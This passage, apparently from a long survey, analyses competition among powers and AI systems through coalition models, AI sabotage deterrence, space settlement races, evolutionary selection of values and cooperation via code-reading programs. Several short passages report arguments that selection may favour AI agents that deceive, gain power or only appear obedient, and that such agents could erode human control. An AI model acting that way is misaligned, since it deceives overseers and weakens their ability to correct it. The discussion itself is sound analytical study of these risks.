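With three or more powers, a state also has to worry that others will combine against it. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models groups in which any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can eliminate the rest. The survivors can then do the same among themselves, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition inside it is both strong enough to take over and itself self-enforcing.

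Suppose three powers have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Any two could defeat the third. But if 4 and 5 eliminated 3, 5 could then eliminate 4. The weaker partner in any pair would run the same risk, so no pair forms. All three survive, although each might prefer to be rid of the others.

Suppose a fourth power of strength 10 joins. The total is now 22, and the original three together have 12, enough to eliminate the newcomer. They can do so safely because they know they can live together afterwards. The newcomer cannot save itself by finding allies, since in any coalition with one or two of the others it would hold more than half of the strength and could turn on them. So the three eliminate the strongest power. If it had more than 12, it would defeat all of them combined. A country that is growing fast but is still below half of the total therefore has reason to fear its neighbours and to try to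 pass half quickly.

Such arrangements are fragile. If the power of strength 5 declines to 4, the two strongest are equal and neither can eliminate the other, so they can trust each other enough to destroy the power of strength 3. If it instead grows to 8, it can defeat the other two together. They might want to unite before that happens, but the stronger of them would eliminate the weaker after they won, so the weaker has little reason to join. Millidge's hope that weaker powers will combine against a leader depends on whether they can live together after winning.

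A moderate advantage for defenders can be worse for a weak power than none at all, while a strong one protects everyone. Suppose that attackers need more than 60 per cent of the total strength to win. In a world of three powers with strengths 3, 4 and 5, the two strongest have 75 per cent and can eliminate the weakest. Afterwards, the power of strength 5 would have only 56 per cent of what remained, too little to eliminate its partner. The two can therefore trust each other enough to attack the third. If attackers needed 80 per cent, nobody could eliminate anybody.

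The model assumes the stronger side always wins and leaves out the damage from fighting, so it overstates how readily partners would turn on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a direct war after defeating Germany together, partly because they expected it to be so destructive. Even so, the model explains how mutual distrust alone could keep several powers in existence, and why a small change in strength could end the arrangement.

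### Deterrence by sabotage

If a rival is about to become much stronger, a state may be able to stop it without going to war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, builds on this possibility. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate.

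Sabotage gives the declining side a less destructive way than war to keep p′ in the attack condition from rising. If the leader knows this, it may not try to raise p′ at all. The theory of preventive war gives this idea some support. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on which shifts in power are large and rapid enough to create a serious danger of war. They argue that such shifts usually come from deliberate investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme, which a rival can deter by threatening to attack. Deterrence then fails mainly when the rival cannot see clearly what is being built.

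MAIM has this weakness. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China will probably both struggle to monitor each other's most advanced projects. Either might miss an advance that would let the other dominate, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack needlessly.

Even good intelligence gathering could produce many false alarms. Suppose that one project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones would show the sign, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. A state that waited for better evidence might act too late.

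*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM can work only if rivals can detect when AI reaches some threshold and interrupt progress early enough to prevent machines smarter than humans. If the last stage consisted mainly of software improvements on existing computers, rivals could have very little time to act after detecting it. A much earlier threshold would be safer, but would also forbid more work that is harmless or useful.

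*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising, and notes that it would make rivals slow each other down rather than speed up. But it considers a permanent halt implausible, and warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation. Cyberattacks and other sabotage are a less drastic alternative to war, but if states protected their AI projects well enough against them, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is an act of war.

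Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expects the strategy to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep the peace, because states with a strong motive to attack a project can still misjudge when to do it.

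Deterrence could still be valuable even if it only slowed the shift in power. In the bargaining model, a shift that would lead to war if it happened in one large step can be peaceful if it happens in several small ones. Delaying the leader also gives the others time to catch up, or to negotiate while they still have something to bargain with.

### The race to settle space

On Earth, new weapons and uneven growth keep changing who could defeat whom. In space, that might eventually stop changing, because the distances are so great and the resources so large.

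Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They imagined taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the sun, which could then power the launches with about six hours of the sun's output. They considered probes travelling at 50, 80 and 99 per cent of the speed of light. At the slowest speed, the probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range, and at the fastest, about 4 billion.

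A rough calculation makes the energy figure plausible. A one-kilogram probe moving at half the speed of light carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, enough for 27 billion such probes, ignoring losses and fuel for braking. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill likewise expects minutes or hours of solar output to be enough to send probes to all the star systems in the Milky Way and the galaxies beyond. Each probe could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival, including telescopes to receive further instructions. The main uncertainty is whether anyone can build such probes and solar collectors, and how soon.

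If claims go to whoever arrives first, small differences in speed matter a lot. Suppose one power launches at 98 per cent of the speed of light and a rival launches six months later at 99 per cent. The rival arrives first at every star more than about 49 light years away, but needs roughly 50 per cent more energy per kilogram. Every settler therefore has a reason to spend more resources on speed, which is the problem in Hanson's colonisation race.

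In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses that race as an example of competition that leaves every participant worse off. All the settlers would prefer to go more slowly and waste less. He considers this easier to solve than some other problems of competition, because everyone wants an agreement. However, an agreement would not attract a settler whose only goal was to expand.

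### Would star systems be safe from attack?

Once settlers have arrived, the outcome depends on whether others can dislodge them. Defence dominance means that territory or resources are much easier to hold than to seize. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that if this is strongly true of star systems, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some systems might later change hands through trade or gifts, but the first allocation would still shape all later ones. Giving ownership to the first arrival would most benefit whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would favour the richest, and an allocation based on a principle would perpetuate any mistake in that principle.

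On Earth, defensive advantages have been temporary. Castles and trenches worked until someone found a way to overcome them. For the balance to last in space, defence would need to keep its advantage as technology advances and still have it at technological maturity.

Distance gives some reason to expect this. An attacker taking over a star system must bring its forces across light years and slow them down on arrival, while the defender can use the energy of a whole star. If the target is 100 light years away, the attacker's latest news of it is a century old, and even the fastest attack takes another century to arrive, so the attacker must guess how strong the defender will be at least 200 years after that news was sent.

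Destroying a settlement may be much easier than seizing one, so space could protect owners from conquest but not from destruction. A one-kilogram object at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as a bomb of about 130 megatons. Launched from 100 light years away, it would arrive about a year after the light from its launch, so the defender would have little warning. Powers might then have to deter each other by threatening retaliation, which could take centuries.

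Few people have estimated the probability of defence dominance in space. One reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk thought it significantly more likely than not, at perhaps 80 per cent, but that is a guess about weapons nobody has designed. The same reader raised the danger of vacuum decay, a process physicists have speculated about, in which empty space would collapse into a lower-energy state and the collapse would spread outward, destroying everything it reached. If anyone could trigger it deliberately, an actor with very few resources could threaten everybody, and defending one's own star system would not help. Peace would then require someone to prevent such attempts everywhere.

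Strong defence dominance could also make the years before settlement more dangerous. A state that expects a rival to claim nearly every star system faces a permanent loss, and the bargaining model predicts that it may fight to prevent this. But the leading state could offer its rival an enormous share and still keep almost everything, since even 1 per cent of the Milky Way contains at least a billion stars. If the leader let the rival launch its own probes first, towards an agreed part of the sky, the rival would not have to rely on any later promise, because the leader could not profitably take the territory back once settlers were established there.

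## What competition does to values

A world could still change even if its borders were secure. If minds with some values multiply faster than minds with others, they will eventually make up most of the population and own most of its wealth, without taking anything by force.

### How a small advantage adds up

The standard model of this process is the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory. Suppose that type i makes up a share x_i of a population and grows at a rate f_i. Its share then changes at the rate

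dx_i/dt = x_i·(f_i − f̄)

where f̄ is the average growth rate of the whole population. A type that grows faster than average gains share. One that grows more slowly loses share, even while its numbers rise.

If there are only two types and their growth rates differ by a constant s, the ratio of the faster to the slower rises by a factor of e^(s·t) in t years. Suppose the faster type starts at one part in a million and grows one percentage point a year faster, so that s = 0.01. The two types are equal in size when e^(0.01·t) equals a million, which takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.01, or about 1,380 years. The faster type reaches 99 per cent of the total after another 460 years.

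Starting from a smaller share makes little difference. A starting share of one part in a billion delays parity by only about 690 years. The size of the advantage matters much more. Parity takes 13,800 years with an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point, and 138 years with an advantage of ten points. All these periods are short compared with the millions of years that a stable order might have to last.

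A "type" can be anything that copies itself or gets others to copy it, such as a mind, a company, a constitution or an ideology. The calculation assumes that the gap in growth rates never changes and that copies are the same type as the original. Most of the disagreement about competition and values is about whether these assumptions would hold.

### The pessimistic case

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything people value. Bostrom presented both as possibilities and did not predict either.

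The first scenario begins with uploads. Engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can then stop doing its own arithmetic and buy it from a specialist, then do the same with language, and finally with decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are outcompeted by more efficient ones. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom grants that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly a human mind, for instance if a language module works well only with a mathematics module made to fit it, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this.

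In Bostrom's second scenario the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, games and friendship no longer help anyone compete, while "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" does. Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, though people now use them partly to display qualities that others cannot see directly. Many such displays exist because of sexual selection, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Having an auditor inspect a mind would also be an easier way to prove its abilities than having it write a poem. Some displays are also pure waste, like the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

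Bostrom attributes the past two centuries of rising incomes, which seem to count against this picture, to a temporary mismatch between human desires and current conditions. Hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible; if they did, men would compete to donate to sperm banks. Children also take a long time to grow up. Population has therefore grown more slowly than the economy. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood. If the number of uploads doubled every week and the economy doubled every four weeks, then after 12 weeks there would be 4,096 times as many uploads but only 8 times as much output, and average income would fall to 1/512 of its starting level. In practice the copying would stop earlier, when a new upload could no longer earn enough to cover its running costs.

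In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a society built on this premise. He calls uploads ems, short for emulations. They live mostly in virtual reality, and they work most of the time because their wages are near subsistence. Most are temporary copies that last for only one short task. Hanson is less troubled by this than most of his readers. On the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show*, he pointed out that human wages have been near subsistence for most of history. *Superintelligence 18*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him comparing people who recoil from such a future to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values.

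The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought that Hanson had made ems too human. Hanson predicts how ems would behave from how people typically behave, but he also expects all the copies to come from a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Caplan asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. People already differ so much that this kind of selection could transform the average mind in one step, without any mutation.

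The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, took the argument beyond evolution. In what he calls a multipolar trap, competitors pursue the same goal, and each can do better at it by sacrificing something else it values. Once one does, the others must follow or fall behind, until all have made the sacrifice and none is ahead. *Notes From Moloch*, a selection of passages from the essay, lists overfishing among the examples. Moloch, a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for a system that everyone hates and nobody chose. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have kept such traps in check, and that technology will weaken all three checks. For example, a factory owner cannot make people work 24 hours a day because they need sleep, but software has no such limit.

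MacInnes's workshop talk on states that reduce protections for their citizens used similar reasoning, according to notes by Schaeffer, who attended. A society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes with other societies, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that looks harmless can therefore reduce welfare if it gives an advantage to institutions that restrict welfare. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The logic seems sound, but the conclusion depends on how often institutions that are good for people make a society less competitive, which is an empirical question.

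### Waste and disadvantage

Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is that competition can leave every participant worse off, as in the race to settle space. The other is that good values can put their holders at a disadvantage against a rival who is content with the result.

Suppose that two powers, A and B, are dividing 100 units of unclaimed land. Each can race for it, at a cost worth 20 units. If both race or neither does, each gets half. If only one races, it gets 80. After subtracting the cost, the payoffs, A's first and B's second, are:

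| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each power does better by racing, whatever the other does. But both prefer mutual restraint to a race, so both would gain from an agreement.

A little goodwill might make an agreement unnecessary. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, argues that niceness can triumph if people are only 95 per cent selfish. Someone who gives a weight of 0.95 to their own payoff and 0.05 to everyone else's will hold back only if the harm to others is more than 19 times their own gain, as it could be when a factory pollutes a city's water. But in the table, racing raises a power's own payoff by 10 and lowers the other's by 30, so each power would need to give the other's payoff a weight above 0.25. A power that cares this much also ends up 40 units behind one that doesn't,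 so repeated competition could erode that goodwill.

Now suppose that B cares only about how much land it holds, not about what racing uses up. It gets 50 units whether both sides restrain themselves or both race, so it gains nothing from mutual restraint. A could still offer B 60 units in return for restraint and keep 40, which is better than the 30 A would have after a race. This deal avoids the waste, but B gets the larger share only because it doesn't mind waste. If B enjoyed racing for its own sake, or if A could not hold B to its promise, even this deal might be impossible.

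### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that actors with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their competitors do. The name comes from a mathematical argument that in some games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it and be a move ahead. The idea had entered discussions of AI by 2017, two years before Christiano's essay on it.

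Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a machine that wants only paperclips. Both need resources and security, so both should behave the same way until the end, when one makes happy beings and the other makes paperclips. If this is right, actors with good values who start with 90 per cent of all resources can expect to keep about 90 per cent. In the replicator equation, every actor then has the same fitness f_i, so the shares never change.

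The assumption concerns values, not who does the work. A parent who hires a security guard still decides what the guard protects, and machines could likewise take every job while still working for human ends. The assumption does require that people can give an AI their own values as easily as any others. Carlsmith sets that technical problem aside because good values might be at a disadvantage even if engineers solved it.

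The hardest case he considers is an agent that values only expansion. When it arrives in a new galaxy, it might burn all the resources there to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip machine couldn't do the same without destroying the resources they came to use.

Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap, because an actor that refuses to lie or steal cannot copy a rival that does both. If the most competitive strategy involves suffering or tyranny, a good actor could copy it only by giving up part of what it was competing for. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks a hundred years is too short to rule out arrangements that are more competitive and much less pleasant.

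People who want biological humans to survive have to protect them, which takes resources and gives an enemy something to threaten. An AI built only to make paperclips has no one to protect, so it has neither disadvantage.

Trying to preserve its values can put an actor at a disadvantage. An actor that does not care what its successors want can skip the work of checking them and let them change in whatever way makes them grow fastest. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt, and these would spread even if their holders grew no faster. An actor that never stops to ask whether its plan is a mistake also has a head start over one that does.

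Copying a strategy also requires understanding it. If people let their AI do only what they themselves can understand, it may be unable to copy a plan too subtle for any human to grasp.

The rival might be just as constrained in some of these cases, since an actor with bad values can also have scruples or dependants, or fear value drift just as much. Carlsmith concedes that he makes the assumption look weak by choosing the opponent freely, since it would be astonishing if good values were as competitive as every other possible set. The failures matter only if someone creates such a rival or competition gradually produces one. He thinks competition might, because each time an agent comes to want power for its own sake, it may gain a small advantage.

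### Spreading first and spending later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, argues that a civilisation that cares about welfare can compete with one that cares only about expansion. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle the universe at the same time. One wants to fill it with rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. The first can do almost the same things as the second until it reaches the most distant galaxies available, and only then turn its resources to welfare.

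The disadvantage could be tiny. Every probe must carry an AI, astronomical maps and a vast technical library. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to this data, and the engines and machinery would weigh far more than the data. Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow a probe by a trillionth. By the time the expanders had travelled 10 billion light years, the civilisation carrying the instructions would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the random variation in the distances between stars.

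In an infinite universe, even this penalty would eventually leave the slower probes with nowhere to expand, because the faster ones would surround them and keep going forever. But only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race must end.

The limit also makes larger costs easier to bear. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so its energy use could double about 44 times before it needed the sun's entire output. Using 100 billion stars like the sun would take 37 more doublings, and 4 billion galaxies of that size another 32, for a total of roughly 110. Suppose two powers start level, and one spends a share c of its investment on present welfare, slowing its growth by that fraction. By the end its rival will be 2^(110·c) times as large:

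| Share spent on present welfare | Rival's final lead | Share of everything left to the slower power |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | Negligible | 50% |
| 1% | 2.1 times | 32% |
| 5% | 45 times | 2% |
| 10% | 2,048 times | 0.05% |

A civilisation that spent 1 per cent on present welfare would lose some of the universe, and one that spent 10 per cent would lose nearly all of it. The table probably overstates the effect, because the speed of light would prevent exponential growth in the later stages.

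Shulman's reply therefore works best for goods that can be postponed. A utilitarian may not mind whether happy lives begin now or in a billion years, but a living person cannot wait that long to eat. The reply also requires settlers to stick to the plan. Hanson agreed that patient settlers could win a large share, but thought they would need a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience.

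Two other conditions must hold after settlement. The probes must keep their instructions intact, which error correction makes easier, and defending a star system must take few resources. If defence takes many, the happy civilisation may have to match its neighbour's weapons for as long as both exist, leaving much less for welfare.

### Variety and cooperation

Millidge doubts that competition eliminates everything except the drive to grow. Plankton live in an ocean that is much the same everywhere and compete intensely for sunlight, yet no super-plankton has replaced all the others. He explains this by noting that the returns to any one ability usually diminish, and that an organism that spends more energy on one ability has less for the rest, so specialists can beat generalists. Each new species also creates opportunities for others that feed on it or live alongside it.

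The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. As a type spreads, its rivals gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Carlsmith makes the related point that competitiveness need not form a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and three strategies can form a circle in which each beats the next.

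The hawk-dove game shows how two types can coexist. Pairs of animals compete for a prize worth 2. Hawks fight until one of them suffers an injury that costs 4. Doves share the prize with each other and retreat from hawks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff is (2 − 4) ÷ 2 = −1. The payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
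|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If x is the share of hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x, and a dove's is 1 − x. The two are equal when x = 1/2. With these payoffs as growth rates, the replicator equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). The share of hawks rises when it is below half and falls when it is above, so the population returns to an even mix after a disturbance.

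A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. More exactly, the alternative must either do worse against the established strategy than that strategy does against itself, or do equally well there but worse against the alternative than the established strategy does. This is a stronger requirement than Nash equilibrium because it also excludes alternatives that could spread without any initial advantage. Here, neither pure hawk nor pure dove is evolutionarily stable, but playing hawk half the time is.

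The mix is stable, but each animal gets only 0.5 on average, half of what it would get in a population of doves. The doves' survival depends on how harmful injuries are. If the harm from an injury fell from 4 to 1, hawks would do better than doves against every opponent and would replace them completely. A digital mind with a recent backup might have much less to fear from a fight than an animal does, and if so, variety that depended on the danger of fighting could disappear.

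Millidge goes further and argues that competition created many of the values people hope to protect. A group whose members help each other can defeat the same number of individuals acting alone. Affection and friendship support this cooperation, anger leads members to punish those who exploit it, and curiosity keeps a learner exploring. Other mammals have similar drives. Human societies later turned these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, which parents could teach their children.

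Millidge's view of spare resources is nearly the opposite of Alexander's. Alexander thinks they let people keep values that do not help them compete. Millidge expects a species with little competition to drift at random, usually toward things that nobody would value. Both effects seem possible. Spare resources could protect art for as long as people wanted it, without ensuring that their descendants would still want it.

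Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions, which AI systems might not meet:

| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Several weaker actors can restrain a stronger one | Gaps in ability could become too large for any coalition to close |
| Gains from working together | Trade leaves both sides better off | Machines with one fixed goal each have less to exchange than people with many wants |
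| Cheating that others can punish | Honesty and fairness help to prevent it | If minds can read each other, cheating may be impossible and these values may have no use |
| Memory and reputation | Those who behave well find partners later | AI systems would probably meet this condition better than humans do |
| Good communication | Actors can negotiate and form alliances | AI systems would probably meet this one too |
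| Limited computing power | Simple rules, such as "do not steal", save calculation | A mind able to work out exactly when betrayal pays would not need the rule |

The land game shows why memory matters. Suppose A and B play it repeatedly, and each responds to a betrayal by racing in every later round. Betrayal then brings 60 once and 30 in each later round, while mutual restraint brings 50 every round. Restraint is at least as good as betrayal if the chance of another round is at least one in three.

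AI systems might also merge, which humans cannot do. The argument that competition leads to kindness assumes separate individuals who have to trade and keep promises to each other, and two minds that could combine would not have to. Millidge accepts that in some of these cases cooperation would survive even though the values behind it disappeared. AIs might never betray one another, but only because they had calculated that they would never gain from it.

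The human record is weak evidence for Millidge's case because, as Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution*, observers exist only on planets where evolution went well enough to produce them. Even if 99.9 per cent of inhabited planets lost their life before intelligence appeared, observers on the rest would see a long history of apparent progress. This objection has less force against Millidge's claim that cooperation evolved many times independently, because the existence of intelligent observers does not obviously depend on affection in other species, such as elephants. But even repeated evolution of cooperation shows only that animals tend to be kind to those who can help or hurt them, and Carlsmith doubts that competition would reward kindness to the weak.

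### Whether selection would act on designed minds

According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the evolutionary forces in Alexander's essay apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way" as to humans. Whether this is true depends on how the agents come into existence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concludes that AIs meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and different variants spread at different rates.

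An equation shows how much each condition contributes. Let z be some trait, such as concern for others, and z̄ its average in the population. Then

dz̄/dt = Cov(f, z) + D

where Cov(f, z), the covariance, measures how strongly the trait goes together with faster growth, and D is the average rate at which the trait changes within each line of descent, through learning or redesign. If half the minds have z = 1, the other half have z = 0, and the first half grow one percentage point a year faster, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025. The average then rises by a quarter of a percentage point a year. If all minds are alike, or if the trait makes no difference to growth, the covariance is zero. Designers who restored the original values in every new generation could make D cancel it.

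Exact copying would eliminate most accidental mutations, but Bostrom thinks new variants would arise anyway. Combining modules from different minds can have unexpected effects, and minds also acquire new abilities and come across new ideas. Preventing every unwanted variant might require a society that banned experiment and never reorganised itself, which he considers undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

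Occasional variants need not take over, though. Suppose that each year one mind in a million turns into an expander, that expanders grow one percentage point faster than the rest, and that others find and correct a fraction r of them. While expanders are rare, their share x follows

dx/dt ≈ 0.000001 + (0.01 − r)·x

The share levels off at one in 10,000 if r is 2 per cent a year, but keeps growing if r is below 1 per cent. So a society could tolerate some failures in copying and education as long as it corrected expanders faster than they pulled ahead. A separate problem is who could do this in a world of independent powers, where a power that refused to correct its own expanders might outgrow the others.

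People largely decide which variants of today's AI spread. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most important selection pressure. This procedure repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score in training. Developers and users add another selection pressure when they discard systems that perform badly. AI systems could adapt much faster than living things or human cultures, because developers can rewrite and recombine software almost at will, and the systems can exchange huge amounts of information.

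In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition among companies and armed forces to produce AI agents that deceive others and gain power. He argues that species that behave selfishly towards others usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI as selfish, even if it has no selfish motive, when it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

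Caplan objects to Hanson that if employers decide which minds to copy, they will choose obedient ones, much as farmers breed docile cattle. Which of these pressures is stronger depends on who controls the copying. A machine that owned its hardware and could pay for its own copies would not have to please anyone. Even while employers are in charge, they can select only for behaviour they can observe, so a machine that merely seemed obedient would spread just as well as one that was.

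Selection also requires room for the winners to grow. In the example with parity after 1,380 years, if the faster type grew by 3 per cent a year, it would by then be about 10¹⁸ times its original size. If resources were fixed, this could not happen unless the other types lost what they had. Bostrom distinguishes two ways to be outcompeted. A type can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep them while its share of a growing total shrinks towards zero. Secure property rights prevent the first outcome, but Bostrom would still call the second a disaster, because the faster-growing types would use resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

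Once every resource had an owner who did not age and could defend it with little effort, the second kind of loss would stop as well. Competition could continue inside each territory among the minds its owner allowed there. Values could spread between territories only by persuasion, or when an owner sold or gave away resources.

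## Cooperation and binding agreements among AI systems

Owners of secure territory could still waste much of its resources on arms, and powers that are not yet secure could lose everything in a war. Both would be better off with an agreement, but if no higher authority can enforce it, each party needs its own reason to keep it.

### Cooperation through repeated dealings

The usual model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. Common payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, just as each power did better by racing for unclaimed land.

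Now suppose that the game never ends and that each player gives the next round a weight δ relative to the current one. Both cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating averages R. A traitor gets T once and P in every later round, an average of (1 − δ)·T + δ·P. Cooperation is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A greater temptation to defect raises it and a harsher punishment lowers it.

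The formula assumes that the victim notices at once. If the victim takes n rounds to notice, the traitor collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.93. AI systems that dealt with each other thousands of times a day and watched each other closely could easily meet even this condition.

In the bargaining model of war, a high δ made peace harder because a declining power cared more about the bad terms it would get later. A high δ helps cooperation here because the players' relative strength doesn't change and the victim of a betrayal survives to retaliate.

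Even when the condition holds, cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Permanent mutual defection is always another. The players could also settle into an unfair pattern in which B always cooperates and A defects every third round, so that A averages about 3.7 per round and B only 2. At δ = 0.9, B will accept this if any departure from the pattern leads to permanent mutual defection, which is worth 1 per round. More generally, the folk theorem in game theory says that if the players care enough about the future, almost any division that gives each of them more than permanent mutual defection can be an equilibrium, so the threat of punishment can maintain an oppressive peace as well as a fair one.

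Punishment can also disappear from a population in which strategies spread according to their success. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that if players are likely enough to meet again, no pure strategy, meaning a fixed rule without randomness, can resist every combination of invaders. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a more tolerant type that retaliates only after two defections in a row does equally well, since nobody defects, so it can spread by chance. Suppose a suspicious type then arrives that defects in the first round and plays tit-for-tat afterwards. Against it, ordinary tit-for-tat falls into endless alternating retaliation and averages 2.4 at δ = 0.9. The tolerant type overlooks the first defection and averages 2.7, so it can replace tit-for-tat.

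*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains that cooperation based on reputation has a similar weakness. Suppose that people give up c to provide a stranger with a benefit b, but only if the stranger has a record of helping others. Free riders cannot invade if q·b > c, where q is the probability of knowing a stranger's record. If the benefit is twice what the helper gives up, q must be above one half. But when there are no free riders, people who help everybody do just as well as those who check records. If they take over, nobody refuses to help free riders, so free riders can return.

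Theorists have found eight norms that avoid this when reputations are either good or bad. Under all of them, a person in good standing can refuse to help someone in bad standing and keep a good reputation. Observers therefore need to know whom a person refused to help as well as how often. Boyd also showed in 1989 that occasional mistakes can make a strategy evolutionarily stable after all. When everyone sometimes defects by accident, strategies that respond differently to defection no longer do equally well, so one cannot spread by neutral drift. An order that depends on reciprocity may therefore last longer if its members sometimes have to punish defection.

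### Agents that read each other's code

Unlike a human negotiator, a program might be able to come close to proving that it will keep a promise, because others can read its code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. He called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium.

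Suppose players A and B face a prisoner's dilemma only once, and both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without a second round in which to punish defection.

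This program is brittle, because one extra space in the text makes two otherwise identical programs defect. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a more flexible program, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

Caspar Oesterheld described a simpler method in 2019. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one level in the chain cooperates outright and every level above copies it. If ε is 0.05, the chain averages about 20 levels. An opponent that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, while one that cooperates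 gets 3. In general, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 1 − ε is at least (T − R)/(T − P). This is the threshold from the repeated game, with the chance of another level of simulation in place of the weight on another round.

Each side has to verify that the program it reads is the one that will act, that the owner cannot swap the program afterwards, and that the program controls everything that matters. A state could publish a peaceful program for its main army and run a second army under a different one. Reading the program would not be enough with today's AI systems. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and its behaviour also depends on its instructions and anything stored in its memory. An inspector would need all of these and some assurance about the computer running them. The inspector would also need a way to predict the model's behaviour from this information,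 and no such method exists yet.

Transparency can also be one-sided, and an agent that can read others' code while hiding its own knows when it can cheat. Even full transparency on both sides doesn't determine how the gains are divided. Tennenholtz found that programs can support the same wide range of divisions as repeated play. If A is first to publish an unalterable program that demands most of the gains, B may do best to accept. Both therefore have an incentive to commit early, perhaps before they understand what they are committing to.

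### Merging

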